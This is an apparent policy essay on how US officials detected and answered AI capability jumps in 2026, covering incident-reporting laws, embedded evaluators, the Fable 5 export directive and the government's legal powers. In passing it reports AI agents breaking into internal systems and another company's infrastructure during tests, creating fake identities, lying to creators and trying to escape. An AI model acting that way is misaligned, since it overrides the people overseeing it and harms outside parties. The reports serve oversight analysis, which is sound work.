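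Outside reviews also tend to come out after a newer model has appeared. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report in May, a month after Mythos had appeared. The lag was longer in the autumn, at nearly four months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) of 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Steady progress may let evidence accumulate, as Herd hopes, but the evidence so far has come late and with wide uncertainty.

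### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

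These deadlines start only when something goes wrong. Under California's SB 53, for example, incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that doubled the speed of research without misbehaving would not count. The law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. But a jump just after one summary could go unreported for most of a quarter. The reports also go to state officials, while the strongest powers over AI companies, such as export controls and the Defense Production Act, belong to the federal government.

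A broader definition of an incident would catch more. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, explaining why it poses no unacceptable danger. They would then have 24 hours to tell a federal agency about anything that weakened a claim in the case. For instance, a company might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled user without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If staff discovered that it could, the company would have to report this even if nobody had attacked anything. This is close to requiring companies to report new dangerous capabilities, but Ortega limits the duty to models that the public can use. He notes that companies could in principle also write such cases for internal use.

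In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company whose unreleased system speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees are frightened but do not know whom in government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government interviews with staff, a hotline answered by people who understand AI, resident inspectors, and pre-agreed triggers for emergency plans. In autumn 2026, AI companies began to let inspectors in, but chose private organizations for the job.

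### Evaluators on site

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This was a real improvement on the access Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it asked for no redactions.

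Under the new terms, METR can say whether Anthropic has removed anything and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material. METR immediately used that right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of research. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable commercial concern and arguably a reasonable safety concern. But the redactions leave officials who read the published assessment with little means of checking its conclusion. Lorica reports that METR itself could not freely examine internal systems or unreleased models.

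OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

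Many safety researchers told NPR they were disappointed with OpenAI's new safety programme, which they said fell far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

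These programmes have a more basic weakness as a way for governments to detect a jump. Apollo and Transluce look for models that misbehave, but a company could gain dangerous power from a model that obeys it perfectly. METR's study of Anthropic's pace comes much closer to what officials would need. But evaluators need the company's permission, and a company that planned to misuse its lead could decline to invite them or let a pilot lapse, though officials might notice that the evaluators had gone.

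### Would a warning move anyone?

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress", even after a run of resignations and public warnings from people inside AI companies. Incidents that summer were harder to ignore. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had changed thinking about safety, but the source was describing a change inside the AI companies.

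Researchers who want governments to halt frontier AI development have tried to work out what a warning shot would need to produce an effective response. The event must happen while there is still time to act, and it must be sudden, vivid, and surprising enough to change people's minds. People must blame AI for it and react by wanting less AI development rather than more. It also helps if somebody has a workable policy ready.

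Few plausible events pass every test. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would be vivid enough, but investigators might never trace it to AI, and the search for a vaccine would give governments a reason to want better AI. Cyberattacks, even without AI, have drawn varying amounts of attention. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused queues for petrol and got the White House involved, but a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours got little attention outside the security profession. A demonstration of far better drone software might startle generals, but they would probably respond by buying the software.

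That last case fails as a warning shot for people who want a halt, but it could still lead to nationalization. Officials could back Aschenbrenner's project without turning against AI. They would only have to decide that AI is too important to leave to a company, and a general who has just watched one drone beat ten may well decide that. So the conditions for a state takeover are looser than those for a halt.

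Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that a shock would lead to good policy. Good safeguards may prevent the small disasters that would have served as warnings, and near misses seldom make headlines. If an attack succeeds, investigators may discover AI's role only after the public has moved on. He worries more that the alarm will be about the wrong thing. If a deepfake swung an election, lawmakers could respond with laws on fake video. Parties would then have fixed positions on AI, and the next shock would change less. He compares such a response to the Maginot Line, which France built against a real threat and the German army went around.

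American politics in 2026 partly supports his view. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that fears about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections, and that objections to data centres were adding to the backlash. Worries about safety were also rising sharply. But a politician could respond to complaints about bills by restricting data centres, without learning anything about what companies were training in them.

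Pessimists also point to warnings that people have already ignored. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, notes that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Covid did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research either. But the essay also gives an example of a drastic response, the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, which Iraq had not carried out. Some officials had already wanted to topple Iraq's government and used the attacks as an opportunity. By the same logic, a fairly minor AI incident could lead to a government takeover of AI companies if influential officials already wanted one.

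Others think concern can grow without a catastrophe. The number of people who take AI risk seriously has grown each year, and much faster since the start of 2026. Lesser incidents and organized campaigns can draw attention, and job losses can create political will. A superintelligence outside politicians' control would also threaten their own lives and power, so on this view they should react as they would to a hostile state. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

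The argument depends on politicians understanding the threat, which they clearly did not in February. But by mid-October, Anthropic had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. No mass-casualty disaster had forced the White House to take up the subject. A voluntary pledge falls far short of government control, so the episode is better evidence that officials can notice the threat without a catastrophe than that they will act firmly once they do.

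### A worked example of timing

Officials who notice a jump and care about it can still act too late. Suppose a company makes a jump that its rivals will need six months to match. During those months, the state cannot get an equally good model from a competitor, and the company alone has whatever advantage the jump brings. The state is too late if it takes more than six months in total to detect the jump, decide what to do and enforce the decision. All the numbers below are illustrative.

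| How the state learns and decides | Detect | Decide | Enforce | Total | Result with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published outside review, existing powers | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 months | 2 months late |
| Inspector reports directly to officials, existing powers | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 5 months | 1 month to spare |
| Inspector reports directly, but Congress must pass a law | 1 month | 9 months | 1 month | 11 months | 5 months late |
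| Inspector reports directly, officials have agreed triggers in advance | 1 month | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2.5 months | 3.5 months to spare |

An inspector saves three months, but that time is lost if officials then have to wait for a new law. If the lead is only three months, the state would act in time only in the last case. Leads that short are realistic. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

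The table assumes that the company's lead stays the same size. If the company used its new model to double its pace while its rivals kept to theirs, after eight months it would be 14 months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. The order that officials had drafted for the original model would then have to restrain a much stronger one. If the whole industry doubled its pace, the state would have three months instead of six to act before rivals caught up.

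A government that notices a jump in the eighth month instead of the fifth can still shut down a data centre if it commands the police and the courts. It loses that option if the company has used the extra months to make the police and the army dependent on its AI, as Cotra fears.

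## How did Washington respond to the jumps of 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than human experts. The Trump administration had come to office promising to keep government out of the AI industry's way. Within four months of the announcement, it had set up a review of new models, forced two off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. It did not take over a company or direct anyone's research. These months are the best evidence so far on whether officials act when they see a capability jump, although the jump was only one of the things that prompted them to act.

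### The first eight weeks after Mythos

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had comparable tools. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the participants. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June.

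Some people in the industry suspected that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was a marketing ploy, but officials also had outside evidence of what the model could do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it and called it a "step up" from earlier models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and a frequent critic of Anthropic, said that this time the company's warning was "more on the real side". He reasoned that a model that writes better code will also find more bugs, and that someone who can find bugs can string them together into an attack. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expected other companies to match Mythos within months. He thought Chinese developers would offer similar models for anyone to download within a year to eighteen months, between April and October 2027.

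The White House first responded by seeking wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Its officials met Dario Amodei on 17 April, ten days after the announcement. In February, during the Pentagon dispute, President Trump had written that his administration would not do business with Anthropic again. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insisted that the company remained a supply-chain risk, but he called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to the broadcaster DW.

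Officials also tried to limit who else could have Mythos. On 29 April, a White House official said the administration opposed Anthropic's plan to give it to roughly 70 more companies and organizations. Safety was one reason, but Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* also cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. The article also reports that a small group of unauthorized users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so there was a security case for caution too. The objection did not last, and on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organizations.

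Meanwhile the administration was considering a more permanent arrangement. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that one plan would make the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. A day later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a broader idea, a formal federal role in vetting all new models before they reached the market. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. That week the Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

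### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. He chose the milder option, first access without a veto. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out a review that works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
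2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count.
3. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Each step after the first requires the developer's agreement. Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a company then limited the model to those partners for another month, officials would have first seen it two months before the public did.

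The test covers only hacking. People who fear private concentration of power worry most about a model that could run AI research by itself, but such a model would escape the review unless it was also unusually good at hacking. This gap may be small for now because, as Sacks pointed out, coding and hacking ability tend to grow together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other ways the review could miss a dangerous model. Developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem.

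Section 3(c) of the order gives the industry a limited assurance that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as ruling out an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. The same article argues that the order nonetheless creates what such a regulator would need most, a government test for identifying when a model has become dangerous. The assurance covers only what that section authorizes, and Section 5 left agencies' existing powers under other laws untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

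### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave the general public Mythos-class abilities, with safeguards meant to stop people from using them for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, the version without the same limits. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that it had spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations, for thousands of hours in total.

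At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received the June 2026 directive, which required it to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports of a deadline as short as 90 minutes. Anthropic said it could not reliably tell on the spot which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. This went further than the order required, but the order left the company little choice.

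The immediate trigger for the directive was a reported failure of Fable 5's safeguards, which reached the government as a complaint from another company. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards between the model's launch and the directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how a US firm, which it does not name, took its concerns about such a finding to senior officials. Capability alone does not explain the directive, because officials had known about Mythos for 66 days and had let Anthropic launch Fable 5 after helping to test it. But capability made the report alarming, since the Commerce Department would hardly have been concerned about a way round a weak model's safeguards.

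The seriousness of the failure is still disputed. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the demonstration exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico that the response was so severe for a different reason, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". On that account, officials called Anthropic because of the finding but issued the order because of the conversation that followed. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, and no official has published evidence that would settle how dangerous the finding was.

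The directive counts against Noah Smith's suspicion that governments will restrict AI as a weapon only after someone has used it as one, because officials had publicly disclosed no attack or specific threat before they acted.

Officials also retreated quickly. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed off the market. The department ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, after a 19-day outage.

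The government kept some control over Anthropic after the order ended. In the letter that lifted it, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not learn from them what would get a model banned or restored. The Atlantic Council article recommends that future emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. That rule would not have shortened this order, but Anthropic would have known during the negotiations that the ban had an end date.

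### OpenAI waits for permission

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had shown its plans and the models' capabilities to officials, who asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach more users. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the broad launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

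This episode comes closest of any in 2026 to what the prediction describes. Officials looked at a new model and slowed its public release, although nobody had reported a safeguard failure in it. But they asked OpenAI to do this rather than ordering it, and the request came two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI has not said that it complied out of fear, but any company in its position would have known what could happen if it refused.

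Google said on 21 July that it too had given government officials access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The June order also directed the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to collect reports of flaws from government and industry, rank them and coordinate repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. The White House did not specify which agency would run it day to day.

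Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also create a central government body with authority to decide which partners could use new AI models, according to a summary in Quartz (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI would need official approval for the lists of organizations in their restricted-access programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the companies had previously chosen these organizations themselves. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

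CNBC's account is plausible given the order's text, but it relies on anonymous sources, so the extent of the government's power over these lists is uncertain. The order let developers "collaborate" with the government to choose trusted partners, and a company that has just seen a model banned may find it hard to tell collaboration from approval. But that provision belongs to the voluntary review, while the order gave the clearinghouse only software flaws to handle. If CNBC is right, officials began using the clearinghouse to control access within days of opening it.

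The review was due by 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the test and the threshold but not the framework, and the official said that unclassified material does not have to be broadcast to everyone. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

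Companies outside the meeting could not find out whether their models were covered. No one outside could learn which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would leave out lower-cost models whose weights anyone can download. This exemption would spare small developers a burden, but it would also leave out the kind of model that Clark expects to have Mythos's abilities by late 2027, though a voluntary American review would have had little influence over a Chinese developer anyway.

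Pressure to publish the framework had little visible effect. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the text in September, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

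The public also lost a source of information about the models. In June, administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the strongest models. Voters and most of Congress may therefore have been learning less about frontier AI while officials learned more.

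### Is it licensing?

Several critics think the administration built a licensing system while denying it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that usually disagrees with the foundation about regulation, reached much the same conclusion in an August piece by Adam Conner. Conner also wrote the October article, so his two pieces should not count as independent judgments.

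A licensing system normally has an authority that can refuse permission, a standard for deciding, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The directive fits this description because it required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use the models. OpenAI's case fits less closely, because no law made the company wait for approval, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had launched without it. The evidence is weaker still for other developers. Google shared a model early, but Forlini reports no order or request that delayed its release.

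These events differed from ordinary licensing mainly because there was no clear standard. A drug company can read what the regulator requires and appeal a refusal, but in June an AI developer could not count on doing either. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the result a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions at individual companies without clear rules. Under such a policy, officials can act very fast because they don't have to write a rule first, but they can also treat two similar companies differently without explaining why.

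Washington moved from voluntary testing to control over the release of AI models and access to them. This is soft nationalization as Cheng and Katzke define it, and it came sooner than their hypothetical scenarios suggested. But the government's strongest measure lasted only 18 days, and it restricted the use of finished models, so Anthropic remained free to train its next one.

### Triggers and delays

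The table compares the episodes. "Days until government acted" counts from the Mythos announcement unless the row gives another starting point.

| Episode | Capability shown | Immediate trigger | Days until government acted | Form of action | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Finding and exploiting software flaws better than human experts | The capability itself | 10 to a White House meeting; 56 to the executive order | Talks, then a voluntary review | Yes, the order led to the August framework |
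| Wider access to Mythos, April | The same | Anthropic's expansion plan and the government's own need for the model | 22 | Informal objection | No, Anthropic added about 150 organizations on 2 June |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Mythos-class abilities in a public model | A reported safeguard failure, which reached officials through another company's complaint | 3 from launch | Export-control directive | 18 days, though Anthropic's commitments remained |
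| GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI's newest models, which officials had previewed | Probably the capability, in the shadow of the directive | None: officials acted before launch | Request for a limited release | 13 days |
| Gold Eagle approvals, reported 17 July | Nothing new | The June order | 101 | Reported control over partner lists | Unclear |
| Review framework, 1 August | Nothing new | The deadline in the June order | 116 | Voluntary, unpublished rules | Yes, and still unpublished on 13 October |

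The government took eight weeks to respond to the capability with a voluntary process, but only three days to respond to a reported safeguard failure with a ban. Even the quickest response in the worked example of timing took two and a half months. Officials needed no new law or long investigation to impose the ban. The American government can evidently get a dangerous model that is already on sale withdrawn within an evening, provided the company complies.

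However, these conditions were favourable for intervention. Amazon's researchers could examine Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. A model used only inside the company has no outside customers who could find a fault and call the White House. Anthropic also obeyed at once, though it disagreed publicly, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen with a company that refused, or one powerful enough to think it could. Cotra worries about a company that is both secretive and ahead of everyone else, and Anthropic was neither in June.

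For estimating how often governments respond to capability jumps, these six episodes are also closer to one observation than to six. They all concern the same danger, hacking, and most stem from Mythos. The order resulted from Mythos, the framework and Gold Eagle resulted from the order, and OpenAI's delay came after the directive.

Even the Fable 5 case is hard to interpret because it involved Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting since February. OpenAI, which had better relations with the government, received a request. Officials may have been harsher with Anthropic because of the feud, or because Fable 5 was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. Both explanations fit the facts about equally well. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration's motives, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

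This one case is enough to refute the claim that an American government is too slow, too ignorant or too fond of the industry to stop a frontier model. But a few months of one administration offer little guidance on whether the next president or another country would do the same. The episode is also weak evidence about whether a government would seize an AI company, since officials got the commitments they wanted from Anthropic without owning any part of it.

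### Break-ins, bills and proofs

Later events in 2026 fit the prediction less well. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. Although these were actual break-ins and the June directive had responded to only a possible one, Forlini's account of the summer's interventions includes no shutdown in response. The August framework wasn't a response either, since Trump had ordered it in June. Officials may have worried less because the models had misbehaved during companies' own tests and no enemy was using them. If so, the administration was more concerned about misuse by foreigners than about losing control of the models, and a jump that raised only the risk of losing control might provoke a weaker response.

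The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has moved more slowly. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had opened that summer. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later in October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. But the inquiry is about whether companies deceived their customers or treated them unfairly, so it might pose little threat to a company that told the truth about an extremely powerful model.

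Congress has not passed a law to restrain frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the definitions are broad enough to cover existing models. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December. Unless the September bill passes before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Center for American Progress mentions two less sweeping proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill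 Switch Act, as early attempts to give officials clearer powers.

The autumn's most impressive capability jumps came in mathematics. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Every executive action in the table came before both results, so none could have been a response to them. The FTC's inquiry and the superintelligence bill also began earlier.

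Neither result fits easily into the system that Washington set up after Mythos. The NSA's test measures hacking ability, which a proof about prime numbers doesn't demonstrate. There was also no new product to withhold, because anyone could check the Riemann proof but the model that had helped to find it was unreleased. An export-control order could still have kept foreigners, including some of Anthropic's own researchers, from using that model. But officials would have had to decide that mathematical skill was dangerous in itself or a sign of danger, and the June order set no threshold for that.

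On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

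## What can the US government lawfully compel?

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials asked, so neither learned what the government could have done to a company that refused. Congress has never passed a law for taking control of an AI company, so officials have to rely on older powers over exports, military purchasing, foreign threats and patents. They can do a company great harm with some of these powers, but none clearly lets a president take a company's models and run them.

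### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require American companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. It can do this by publishing a rule for a whole industry or by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, and neither needs a judge's approval or a vote in Congress. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular customers in China. Its letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national.

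Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that worry.

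The order's treatment of remote access was also new. Fable 5 users send text to a remote computer and get text back, but never receive the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting foreigners use software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the department's website in late June, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

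Export controls can also apply inside the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's country. The rule probably covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights. It is much less likely to cover a foreign customer, because the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough unless the technology is actually revealed.

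Commerce could answer that a foreign company can question a model millions of times and train a copy on the replies, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to working backwards from a finished program to its source code. Doing so is laborious but possible, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested more narrowly that a single reply could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That might justify blocking certain replies, but the June letter restricted the models themselves.

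One of Anthropic's customers made these arguments in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in Washington, asking the judge to vacate the directive and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Commerce lifted the directive a week later, which left little for a judge to vacate, and there is no known ruling on whether remote access is an export. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no precedent to cite, although it will have good arguments. It will also have fewer ways to challenge the letter than most regulated companies have, because Congress exempted export-control decisions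 from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agencies.

Even if Commerce's reading is right, export controls can only keep a model from foreigners. In June, Anthropic had not checked its customers' nationality. A company that had already done so could have kept selling the model to Americans and letting its American staff use it internally.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fulfil it ahead of other orders. The president can delegate this power to federal departments and doesn't need a court's approval to use it. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The act also lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden used this power in 2023 to make AI developers report large training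 runs.

A president could plausibly use the act to make a company sell the army a model it already sells to others. It is less clear whether he could make the company change the model or its terms. The regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on military use are among its usual terms. The government could reply that those limits exist only in the contract, so it would be ordering the same model with two clauses deleted.

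The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, as the fictional president does with computing power in *AI 2027*. To control how chips are distributed across the civilian market, a president would have to find that they were scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. The president cannot use the act to take ownership of property, because Congress let the original power to requisition it lapse in 1953.

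### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with this act in February 2026, in a dispute that was otherwise about the government's power as a customer. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. He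 repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to read these threats as anything but bargaining, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

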